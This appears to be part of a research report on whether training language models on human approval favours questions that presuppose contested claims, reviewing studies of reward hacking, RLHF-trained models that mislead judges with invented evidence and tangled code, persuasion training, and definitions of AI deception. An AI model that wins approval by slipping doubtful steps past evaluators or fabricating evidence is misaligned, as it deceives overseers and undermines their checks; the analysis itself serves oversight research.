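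If the argument is right, training on approval should make presuppositional wording more common mainly at contested steps. At settled steps, such wording might barely change or even become rarer. This prediction is more useful than one of a general rise in phrases like "now that", which could have many other causes.

The prediction assumes that the model's choice of wording can depend on how doubtful a step is. If a single logit set the wording for every step, training would push it up or down according to the average advantage, and the resulting habit would apply to settled steps too.

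The share of doubters who let a claim pass would probably fall below 79% if the claim were too surprising to miss. For example, almost any engineer would object to the question "Now that steel no longer rusts, would a yearly inspection be enough?" Reward for approval should therefore most strongly favour presupposing steps that many judges would doubt if asked, but that don't stand out when a question mentions them in passing.

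*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. This is also an argument about selection, so it is not independent evidence that the effect occurs.

### Why more judges do not remove the bias

Asking more people would not solve the developer's problem, because a larger sample reduces only random error. If ten judges answer the combined question, the share who approve will typically be off by about 13 percentage points from the share in the whole population of judges. With a thousand judges, the typical error is about 1.3 points. The developer would then have a more precise estimate of the same 80%, but still wouldn't know what those judges would have said about the crack.

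The debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has this limitation because it settles a disputed step by comparing the raters' answers with the first model's forecast of those answers. If the model forecasts that 80% of people will approve the combined question, and 80% do, the model wins, and a larger sample can only confirm the forecast.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the general problem. They consider a panel of judges, each of whom scores an output with some error. Part of the error is common to the whole panel, and the rest is specific to each judge. If these parts are independent, the variance of the panel's average error is

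variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part) / (number of judges)

Suppose the shared part of judges' error has a variance of 0.01 and the individual part has a variance of 0.09. A single judge's error variance is 0.10. Averaging nine judges reduces it to 0.02 and averaging 900 reduces it to 0.0101, but no number of judges brings it below 0.01. If presuppositional wording makes most people more lenient, that leniency belongs to the shared part.

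Agreement among the judges does not rule this out. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every score is a tenth too high, the scores look the same as accurate scores for an output that is a tenth better. Finding the error requires outside information about quality, or an assumption that can take its place.

Majority voting can strengthen the pressure. If a panel of eleven judges decides each question by majority, and each judge answers independently with the invented probabilities above, the panel approves the combined question about 99% of the time and the open question about the crack only half the time. The approval advantage rises from 0.315 to about 0.49. A majority would help if fewer than half of the individual judges approved the combined question, because the panel would then reject it more reliably than a single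 judge would.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that a procedure can deal with noise by sampling enough answers, but can deal with systematic error only by asking different questions. It also warns against relying on a low overall error rate, because even if people are wrong on just 1% of the questions they normally encounter, a trained debater could learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. A model that words its own sub-questions could do the same by phrasing ordinary questions in ways that lead people to judge them wrongly.

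Two experiments with automated judges fit this analysis, although neither tested presuppositions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it, because they all made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators at first got better at grade-school maths problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

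### What a learned reward model changes

In practice, the reward often comes from a reward model rather than directly from the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what the developer wants, such as correct answers, what human evaluators approve under time pressure, and the automatic reward used in training. The automatic reward shares the evaluators' weaknesses because it imitates their judgments.

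A reward model can learn a bias that appears in little of its training data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding examples favouring formats such as lists significantly changed a reward model's preferences, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Several training methods then easily exploited those preferences. But formatting is probably easier for a reward model to pick up than a presupposition, because it is visible on the surface of the text.

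The reward model can also fail to learn the bias, either because its training data never included the same step worded both ways or because it is too crude to distinguish the two wordings. Shapira and colleagues prove that when a reward model fits human preferences imperfectly, a human bias is guaranteed to appear in the reward only if it exceeds a margin that depends on the model's average error. They also show that the strength of people's preferences matters, so if the combined question narrowly wins most comparisons but loses a few almost unanimously, the learned reward may favour the neutral wording.

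The reward model may also favour "now that" for a reason that no human judge shares, such as a preference for short justifications. Training would then spread the wording even if no judge ever accommodated a presupposition. A developer who wants to predict the effect of training therefore has to measure the wording's advantage on the reward used in training, as well as on human verdicts.

### Selection without further training

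A developer can also select for approval without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n candidate justifications and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this favours any behaviour that is overrepresented among high-scoring outputs. Best-of-n sampling cannot favour a wording that appears in none of the candidates.

In the bridge example, suppose an accurate reward model scores every justification by its probability of approval, giving the presuppositional version 0.72 and the neutral version 0.405. The developer then picks a presuppositional version whenever at least one candidate uses that wording. If each candidate has a 10% chance of using it, this happens about 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with sixteen.

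Selection is much weaker if the developer instead gets a single yes-or-no verdict on each candidate and picks at random among the approved ones. The share of presuppositional wording then cannot rise above about 16%, however many candidates there are, because an approved neutral version is as likely to be picked as an approved presuppositional one. Selection therefore becomes stronger when a precise estimate of average approval replaces noisy individual verdicts.

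Shapira and colleagues split questions by whether the reward model, on average, scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it. As the selection argument predicts, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common where agreement scored higher and less common where correction did. This supports the mechanism, but it does not show that presuppositional wording earns the higher reward that the mechanism requires.

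### Weak signals, small effects and easier tricks

One objection is that a single verdict on a long justification carries very little information about any one phrase. Suppose the bridge argument had twenty more questions, each with an approval probability of 0.9. The whole argument would then pass about 5% of the time with neutral wording and 9% with presuppositional wording. The advantage of presuppositional wording falls from 0.315 to about 0.04, and at β = 0.1 its frequency rises from 10% to only 14%.

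This slows the process but doesn't remove the signal. With a starting share of 10%, roughly 2,300 verdicts would make the difference twice its standard error. Getting that many human verdicts on long arguments would be expensive, but a reward model can supply them cheaply. The pressure also grows as the rest of the argument improves, because the contested step becomes a more common reason for failure.

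Training can produce and spread a verbal habit that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit mainly to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

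The habit of using creature metaphors also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, possibly helped by the reuse of model-written answers as training data. Presuppositional wording might similarly spread from contested steps to settled ones. But creature metaphors are a natural part of a playful style, so the reward probably favoured them more clearly than an engineer's verdict would favour "now that".

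A related objection is that differences in content would outweigh a small effect of wording. The invented advantage of 0.315 may well be far too large. In the previous section's example of 100 judges, only a quarter of the doubters let the claim pass, and about 8% of the others objected. With those rates, the advantage in the bridge example is about 0.07, and at β = 0.1 the wording's probability rises from 10% to 18%.

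At the optimum, if two justifications have the same content and differ only in wording, training changes their relative odds by a factor of exp(advantage/β), however much the rewards for other justifications vary. Content can still affect how common the wording is overall. If the starting model mostly uses presuppositional wording in careless arguments that judges reject anyway, training will make those arguments rarer, and the wording may become rarer too.

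Research on vocabulary suggests that small preferences can affect a model's wording. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after human-feedback training. When continuing scientific abstracts, the later version used the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often. They then asked people to choose between paired abstracts that differed in how many of the increasingly used words they contained. In about 4,000 usable ratings, people preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

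If a reward model learned this preference exactly, on the log-odds scale that many reward models use, the reward gap would be log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. With β = 0.1, the odds of choosing the preferred abstract would rise by a factor of 2.6. But the study does not prove that such a preference caused the change in Llama, because the two versions' training also differed in other ways. The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", fits that explanation poorly, since people chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

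The most serious objection is that the model may find easier ways to win approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on question answering and programming, approval rose but correctness hardly improved. The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments, and they wrote programs that were harder to read. The researchers did not report presuppositional questions among these tactics, but the models had little reason to ask questions because they were writing arguments and programs.

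Such tactics can reduce the advantage of presuppositional wording. Suppose the model learns to invent sensor readings so convincing that judges approve the open question about the crack 90% of the time. If 79% of the remaining doubters still let the presupposition pass and 1% of the other judges still object to it, the advantage of presupposing the step falls from 0.315 to about 0.055. At β = 0.1, the presuppositional wording would then rise from 10% to 16%, rather than to 72%.

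Invented readings are easier to penalise than presuppositions, however, because a developer can check a reading against the sensor's records. The question "Now that the crack has stopped growing, would a yearly inspection be enough?" contains no reading to check. If the developer penalised invented readings and the judges became doubtful again, presupposing the step would regain most of its advantage.

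## What have experiments on language models shown so far?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested the selection argument on presuppositions. To do so, experimenters could train two copies of a model that justifies its conclusions through sub-questions, one on the judge's verdict and the other on something else, such as whether the conclusion is right. They would then count how often each copy's sub-questions presuppose a contested step.

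So far, researchers have done the two halves of this test separately. Some have counted presuppositions or leading questions in the writing of models they didn't train themselves, which helps to show whether the wording is common enough for training to reinforce it. Others have trained models to win approval or to persuade, but haven't counted presuppositions. Their experiments show whether rewarding a model for approval makes its weak arguments more convincing to people.

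### Presuppositions in imitation political speeches

The most detailed count of presupposed content is in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025), which compares eight speeches by Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein with eight that ChatGPT-4 wrote in their names. Each prompt named the politician, the party and the occasion, quoted the first lines of a real speech, and asked ChatGPT to continue it for about 4,000 characters on immigration or the European Union.

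The researchers looked for presuppositions with questionable or possibly false content, which they call "potentially manipulative". They found 278 in the sixteen texts, and ChatGPT used them more often per thousand words than the politicians did. In one speech it wrote for Le Pen, for example, ChatGPT mentioned "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control". The phrase presupposes that immigration policy has been out of control, which many voters would dispute.

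ChatGPT and the politicians favoured different triggers. The researchers counted six common verbs of change, such as "defend", "protect" and "build", when they carried a questionable presupposition. ChatGPT used them 51 times (about 17 per 10,000 characters), and the politicians used them 18 times in longer texts (about 4 per 10,000). The gap was wide for Schlein (17 uses by ChatGPT against 2) and narrow for Macron (13 against 10). The politicians used definite descriptions, such as Schlein's "your inhuman decree", more often, about 18 times per 10,000 characters against ChatGPT's 11.

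Many of ChatGPT's presuppositions came in stock phrases. Its speeches for Le Pen, Macron and Schlein all called for building a certain kind of Europe, with different adjectives to suit each politician. "We must build a Europe that listens" suggests that the present one does not. Garassino and colleagues think that ChatGPT reproduces such phrases because they are typical of political speeches, without understanding how they affect an audience. If so, these phrases are an example of accidental wording.

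The counts depend on judgement, because two of the researchers decided together which presuppositions were questionable and dropped the cases on which they could not agree. The counts also depend on genre. Politicians presuppose doubtful claims far more often than university lecturers do, so a model that imitates politicians will probably do so more often than one that writes about bridges.

ChatGPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback before the researchers used it, so the speeches do not show how a model writes without such training. The researchers suspect that this training explains part of the pattern. Definite descriptions in the corpus mostly served to criticise opponents, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid hostility. Training for a pleasant tone may therefore have changed the mix of presuppositions as a side effect. Testing this would require generating the same speeches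 with the model as it was before that training.

### Questions that models ask in interviews

Interviews are a closer comparison than political speeches, which do not ask a judge for anything. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built an automated interviewer out of several language models. Workers from seven professions talked about how they use AI, 35 of them with SparkMe and another 35 with an existing system called MimiTalk. The researchers checked the interviews for leading or suggestive questions and found "only minimal instances" from either system.

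This is evidence against the idea that models ask loaded questions whenever they ask a series of questions. But these interviewers were under a different kind of pressure from the one this report is about. SparkMe chooses questions by their predicted score. Every second turn, a planning component simulates three ways the interview might continue and estimates a score for each. The score rises when the interviewee covers a topic on the researchers' list or brings up a relevant new theme, and it falls with each extra question, but the interviewee's agreement doesn't raise it.

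The penalty for extra questions could still favour presuppositions. An interviewer who wants to know how someone uses AI to test her own reasoning could first ask whether she does, but can save a question by assuming that she does and asking only how.

In a published example, a language model played a legal professional interviewed by SparkMe. In the simulation, the planner's question was "do you ever intentionally use AI in ways that invite error or ambiguity". SparkMe's question to the interviewee was then "how do you intentionally design your interactions to maximize those moments of insight". The second question presupposes that the interviewee does this on purpose, and the simulated interviewee accepted this assumption. One exchange cannot show that the penalty caused the change, and something earlier in the interview may have justified the assumption. A check for leading questions might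 also miss the second question, because it does not push the interviewee towards a particular answer.

Five experts in qualitative research rated twenty of the interviews with human participants without knowing which system had conducted them. They rated SparkMe higher than MimiTalk on responding to what people said (4.00 against 2.95 out of five) and on probing (3.85 against 2.70). MimiTalk scored higher on preserving participants' authorship of their own accounts (4.20 against 3.75). Of the three ratings, this is probably the most relevant to whether questions presuppose contested steps, but with so few interviews the difference could easily be due to chance.

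In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) studied interviews in which software analysts ask people what they want from a product. They took twenty moments from real interviews and had GPT-4o write the next question. One group of 64 people rated GPT-4o's questions on a six-point scale, and another 64 rated the questions the human interviewers had asked.

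| | Human interviewers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Clarity | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of an informative answer | 4.6 | 4.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Shen and colleagues then used earlier research to list fourteen mistakes that interviewers make. The list includes jargon, vagueness and failing to follow up on a contradictory answer, but not leading questions or questions that take an unconfirmed claim for granted. The study therefore did not measure how often GPT-4o asks either kind.

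Asking about several requirements at once is the mistake on the list that most resembles the combined bridge question. The researchers told GPT-4o to write thirty questions that avoided all fourteen mistakes, and it still made this one in 12 of the 30. Across all the mistakes, its questions failed 66 of 420 checks. But GPT-4o also did the checking, and it tends to be stricter about this mistake than people are. In an earlier part of the study, it found the mistake in 12 of 30 questions by human interviewers, while a human analyst found it in 7.

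The choice of rating scales also matters for training. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on human preferences about the quality of interviews. If raters judged questions only on relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they invite, a question would not score lower for presupposing a contested step. The combined bridge question, for example, is relevant and clear, and it invites an informative answer.

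### Rewarding a model for convincing people

Wen and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on the other half of the test, because they used common training methods and then had people judge the results. Their models had about seven billion parameters and are small and weak by current standards.

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 in two ways, each using a different reward model to score its output. One reward model imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

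In the programming task, the model wrote a short program to solve a problem. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues built a substitute. They had noticed that people check a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

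The researchers then asked people to judge outputs the models gave before and after training, on 250 questions from each task. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the question answering, and 10 students judged the programming. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Judges earned more for correct judgements, and during a trial phase the researchers had dropped people who were often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

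| | Answers, reward from judged arguments | Answers, reward from chat preferences | Programs, reward from simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

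The first two rows of the table also show roughly how the extra approvals were split between wrong and correct outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving one more correct output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the rise in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in approved correct outputs is half their difference (approval minus error). Out of every 100 outputs, the judges approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones after training, while the number of correct ones they approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0.

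So nearly all the gain in approval came from outputs that the judges should have rejected. The selection argument predicts something similar for contested steps. The loss of approved correct answers in the first case may be due to chance. Whatever made the wrong arguments more convincing may also have made some judges less likely to accept the right ones, as an unnecessary "now that" might.

The judges do not seem to have been careless. On question answering, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three cases, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The approval rates for wrong outputs come from only about a hundred outputs per case, so the exact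 figures are uncertain, but increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

An engineer with a week to judge the bridge argument is in a better position than someone with three minutes to check a claim against a long passage. The judges also gave one verdict on each whole answer, and the model's output included no questions for them. The experiment supports the general claim that reward for approval can make wrong answers harder to reject, but it does not show that presuppositions are one of the ways this happens.

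### The same training, with correct answers as the reward

Any further training might make a model more fluent, and so make its mistakes harder to spot. To check this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the model for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

This time correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the other rewards. On programming, the judges also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The results therefore seem to depend on the reward and not just on the extra training.

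On question answering, the model's explanations did not become convincing, and judges often chose "not sure", which the researchers counted as withholding approval. This fits the earlier point that a reward for correct conclusions does not affect the model's choice of wording. Such a reward would therefore not remove presuppositional wording that the model already uses.

These two kinds of training are close to the pair that a direct test needs, because they started from the same model, used the same method and differed only in the reward. The remaining step would be to count how often each trained model's arguments presuppose a doubtful claim. Wen and colleagues have published their code, so another group could repeat the training and do this count fairly cheaply. The test would still cover arguments rather than sub-questions.

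### What changed in the models' wording

To find out why the trained models were more convincing, Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the judges' explanations of their verdicts. On question answering, they found three main changes:

- **Evidence.** Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model cited figures for what open access would add to the British and American economies, and the judge accepted the answer because of the statistics.
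- **Consistency.** The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model more often kept to one.
- **Fallacies.** The trained model confused causes and effects in subtler ways, so judges were less likely to notice.

None of these is presuppositional wording, and in the published examples the trained model mostly states its doubtful claims openly. Asked about a science-fiction story, it gave a wrong answer, said outright that the text established it, and supported it with a quotation. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers sounded assertive. If judges reward confidence, a model may win more approval by stating that the crack has stopped growing than by presupposing it in a question about inspections.

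However, the absence of presuppositions from the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers relied partly on judges' explanations of their own verdicts. A judge who overlooks a presupposed claim will not mention it. Finding such cases would require checking the arguments for presuppositions independently of the judges' comments.

The reward models may also have been unable to tell the two wordings apart. Garassino and colleagues describe tests by Kabbara and Cheung (2022) on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. "It is Helena that talked about Cheryl" presupposes that somebody talked about Cheryl. The models always recognised that this contradicts "no one talked about Cheryl", but they did much worse on contradictions without the words "no one", so they were apparently relying on those words rather than on the presupposition. If a reward model relies on similar surface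 cues, it may score the two versions of the bridge argument alike, even if people would not. Newer models may handle presuppositions better, so this is a reason for caution about results from 2024 but does not predict how current systems behave.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues did measure a feature of style. Programmers often divide a program into helper functions that each do one small job a reader can check separately. The wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than those from the original model. In one case, the original model put its mistake in a short function called "check", where a judge could easily find it. The trained model's program had no such function, so judges had to rely on their own tests. The program passed all of those but only 27% of the full set of tests.

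A helper function is in some ways like neutral wording, because it lets a reader check one step separately. The trained model wrote fewer helper functions, and its mistakes became harder to see. This resembles the predicted effect but may not be an instance of it.

But training could not have selected tangled code for its effect on readers, because no reader took part in it. The model earned its reward when the program passed two automatic tests, and a readable program that behaves the same way passes the same tests. The loss of readability was probably a by-product of whatever helped the programs pass simple tests, though it still misled people afterwards. An experimenter who found more presuppositions after training could likewise wrongly conclude that training had selected them for their effect on people, unless she checked that the reward differed between wordings with and without the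 presupposition.

### Training models to persuade

More recent experiments have trained models to change people's minds, which differs from winning their approval. A reader can approve of an argument for something she already believes, or move slightly towards a view while still rejecting the argument for it. Even so, if training on success with readers reliably made text more persuasive, the models might learn to use presuppositions, among other features.

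Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because otherwise it refused requests to write more persuasively. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a dataset that recorded how far people agreed with a claim before and after reading each argument. In the last stage, which they call preference optimisation, they paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had shifted its readers' agreement more.

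They then recruited 835 people in the United States. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court, and reported their position before and after reading. The texts came from the model at one of the three stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The models tailored their texts to the reader's profile.

The second-stage model, trained to imitate persuasive arguments, shifted attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the model trained only on conspiracy websites. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was not significant. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, with a difference of −0.01. The effect of training also depended on what readers initially thought.

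This result is some evidence against the selection argument, because the last stage explicitly favoured whatever had worked better on human readers and had almost no effect. GPT-4's result also suggests that ordinary training on human feedback does not automatically produce text that changes minds.

There are three reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the failure of the last stage. The researchers took the pairs from the same dataset that the model had already been through ten times in the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn. They also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, at least ten times lower than any they tried in the second stage. And they chose among training settings by having another model rate the output for coherence rather than persuasiveness.

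The selection argument also relies on the model being rewarded for its own wording. In this experiment, the model learned from a fixed set of arguments and never received such a reward. If hardly any of the pairs differed in what they presupposed, the training had little to select. Even if many did, the experiment measured success by attitude change, so its results can't show which features of the wording persuaded people.

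Selecting among a model's own outputs may work better. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a much larger study, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which training for persuasion and the choice of prompt raised persuasiveness far more than using a bigger model did. The training method was best-of-n sampling, in which a specially trained judge model chose among the candidate outputs. This shows that selection can make political messages more persuasive, but a judge model's choice differs from a human verdict on a justification.

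Reinforcement learning has also produced persuasive systems. Dalmiere and colleagues describe one from 2022 that asked people for donations. Its reward combined persuasiveness, emotion, politeness, coherence and lack of repetition. If such a system's questions began to presuppose more, it would be hard to tell whether the reward for persuasiveness or the reward for politeness was the cause, since an indirect question often sounds more polite than a blunt one.

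Another project in their survey comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, posted at about the same time and similar in meaning, where one had received many more likes than the other. They used the 1.57 million pairs they found to train a small model to rewrite text more persuasively. By their measure, it did better than models such as GPT-4.

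A like is a simple form of human approval, and the tweets in each of these pairs share an author and most of their content. Researchers could check whether the more popular tweet in a pair tends to presuppose more, and whether this depends on how doubtful the presupposed claim is. This would be an easy way to get a first estimate of the approval advantage in natural text, but it would need a control for other differences between the tweets, such as length and tone. Another limitation is that people who like a shampoo advertisement are not checking whether its claims are true.

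## Could this happen without deliberate deception?

Training can make a wording more common even if the model doesn't represent why it works. The formula for a single choice of wording has no term for the model's beliefs about the judge. So if "now that the crack has stopped growing" wins approvals, training on the judge's verdict will favour it, even in a model that has never represented a judge overlooking anything.

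A particular model might still choose the wording on purpose. The same wording of the combined bridge question could come from a habit of phrasing, indifference to whether the crack has stopped growing, or a prediction that the judge will overlook the crack.

### Habit, indifference and foresight

Suppose that early in training the model sometimes puts a "now that" clause in front of a question about inspections. Judges approve justifications with this wording more often, and each update makes the model a little more likely to use it in similar places. Eventually the model uses it whenever an argument reaches a step with noisy readings. The model may represent the readings as noisy, which would concentrate the habit at contested steps, but it represents nothing about the person who will read the question. Similarly, a shop assistant can learn to ask "Which size would you like?" without ever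 wondering why it sells more shirts than "Would you like one?" In the terms used here, the model's wording is strategic, because approval selected it, but not deliberate.

An indifferent model's wording doesn't depend on whether the crack is still growing. Suppose the readings at one bridge show that the crack stopped growing two years ago, while those at another show that it lengthened last month. The model writes "now that the crack has stopped growing" for both, because the case for waiting depends on that claim at both. If judges approve the two justifications equally often, training on their approval doesn't reward the model for consulting the readings.

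This resembles bullshit as the philosopher Frankfurt described it in *On Bullshit* (1988). He took its essence to be an "indifference to how things really are". A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Bullshit can therefore be true, as an article in Philosophy Now points out, just as the indifferent model is right about the first bridge. The resemblance is only partial, because Frankfurt's bullshitter is trying to get away with something, and the model need not be trying to do anything.

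Habit and indifference can also occur together, but a model could have the habit without the indifference if it wrote the clause only when the readings supported it. It would then presuppose only claims it had evidence for, though the judge still wouldn't get to check them.

With foresight, the model predicts that the judge would say "no" if asked openly about the crack but would let the claim pass if she were busy thinking about inspections, and it words the question accordingly. The wording is deliberate, but the model need not treat the crack as still growing. It might treat the crack as stable and the judge as too cautious, and choose the wording so that her caution doesn't lead her to withhold approval.

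### Which of these count as deception?

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines deception in the traditional way, as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. Foresight fits this definition if the model doesn't believe that the crack has stopped. If the model does believe it, it hasn't deceived the judge about the crack, but it may have deceived her about whether anyone has established that the crack has stopped.

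Biologists need a definition of deception that doesn't require intent. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond, but few people would say that they plan what the males will believe. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore proposed that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intent in the definition. A definition has to separate deception from accidents, and when a sender benefits from misleading, some mechanism, such as natural selection, reinforces the signal, so the receiver isn't misled by accident. In training on approval, this mechanism is the update to the model.

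Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state q by how much it changes the probability of that state:

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q given m) / P(q) )

Suppose the judge initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the crack having stopped, and the combined question raises it to 0.8. The question then carries about 0.68 bits for "stopped" and −1.32 bits for "still growing". If the crack is still growing, this is misinformation. The model also does better than it would if the judge knew the truth and rejected the argument, while the city does worse. The question is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, whether the model asked it out of habit, indifference or foresight. If the crack has stopped, the same question moves the judge towards the truth about the crack.

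Fallis and Lewis accept this general approach but argue that Skyrms's formula covers too much, because it treats a signal as misleading whenever it raises the probability of any false state. Suppose the judge thinks the crack is equally likely to have stopped, to be growing slowly or to be growing fast, and it is in fact growing slowly. A question that begins "Now that the crack is no longer growing fast" rules out fast growth and leaves the other two possibilities at one half each. The judge is now closer to the truth, but the question still counts as misleading under the formula because the probability of "stopped" has risen from a third to a half. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that such theories classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

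Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirements of benefit and harm, because white lies can help the listener and sometimes harm the speaker. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it does leave someone misinformed. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists, as pumping blood explains why hearts exist. This definition suits a model whose training has ended, because past rewards can still explain why the model uses the phrase even though it no longer receives any.

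Under the definition, it also matters why the phrase won extra approval. If "now that" spread because doubters overlooked the crack, its function is to mislead. If it spread because a reward model scored short justifications higher, its function is brevity, and any false belief is a side effect. A judge could be equally misled in both cases, but only the first would count as deceptive.

Sahbane and colleagues keep belief and intention but define both through behaviour. In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9, and an enemy wants to attack only if it is weak. A weak army gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for avoiding an attack. The enemy attacks if the army retreats but holds off if it defends, so a weak army gets 2 points by bluffing and only 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain to hold off anyway, the weak army would retreat and get 3, so by their definition it bluffs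 in order to prevent the attack.

We can apply the same test to the bridge example by asking what the model would do if approval were guaranteed. A model that chose its wording to get past the judge might go back to asking about the crack openly. A model with a fixed habit would keep writing "now that", so by this test it doesn't intend to get approval. But if training were still running, guaranteed approval would remove the advantage that had made the phrase common. Whether the system has an intention may therefore depend on whether "the system" means the trained model alone or the model together with its training.

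An indifferent model can still count as deceptive under this definition. Sahbane and colleagues say that a system believes a claim only if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. A model that writes the same question whatever the readings show therefore does not believe that the crack has stopped. The definition requires only that the model lack this belief, not that it believe the crack is growing. If the model would also change its wording once approval no longer depended on the wording, it counts as a deceiver.

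The table assumes that the crack is still growing, that the question leaves the judge believing it has stopped, and that training on approval spread any habit or indifference.

| | Misleads the judge and benefits the model | Has the function of misleading | Intends the verdict without believing the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Yes | Yes, if the phrase won approval by misleading | No, if the trained model would not change its wording |
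| Indifference | Yes | Yes, if the phrase won approval by misleading | Yes, if the model would change its wording once approval was guaranteed |
| Foresight | Yes, if it happens systematically | Yes, because the model chose the wording to mislead | Yes, unless the model believes the step |

Definitions written for AI fall between these positions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Approval is such an outcome, but it is unclear whether a habit pursues anything. In a later survey with the same main title, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) look at effects instead of intention, but one of their conditions compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, which is hard to apply to a model that has no belief about the crack.

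Chen and colleagues also list three observable marks of a strategy: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. A habit reinforced by approval can have all three. Chen and colleagues reserve "bullshit" for cases in which any benefit from indifference to the truth is incidental. If approval made the model indifferent, the benefit isn't incidental, so the wording counts as deception in their sense.

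Much of this disagreement is about the word "deception". Everyone could agree that the judge has a false belief and that the phrase is common because it won approvals, and still disagree about whether to call this deception. But the choice of word can affect who gets the blame. If the phrase is a habit, the people who chose the reward and approved the arguments are mainly responsible, and calling the model deceitful draws attention away from them.

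The remedies differ as well. Training the model to ask about each step separately might be enough to break a habit. An indifferent model could obey that rule and still assert whatever its argument needs, so the developer would have to make its claims depend on the readings. A model with foresight could still predict what the judge overlooks. If the developer penalised the phrase "now that", the model might ask whether the crack is "stable" and rely on the judge misunderstanding the word.

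### Unintended by whom?

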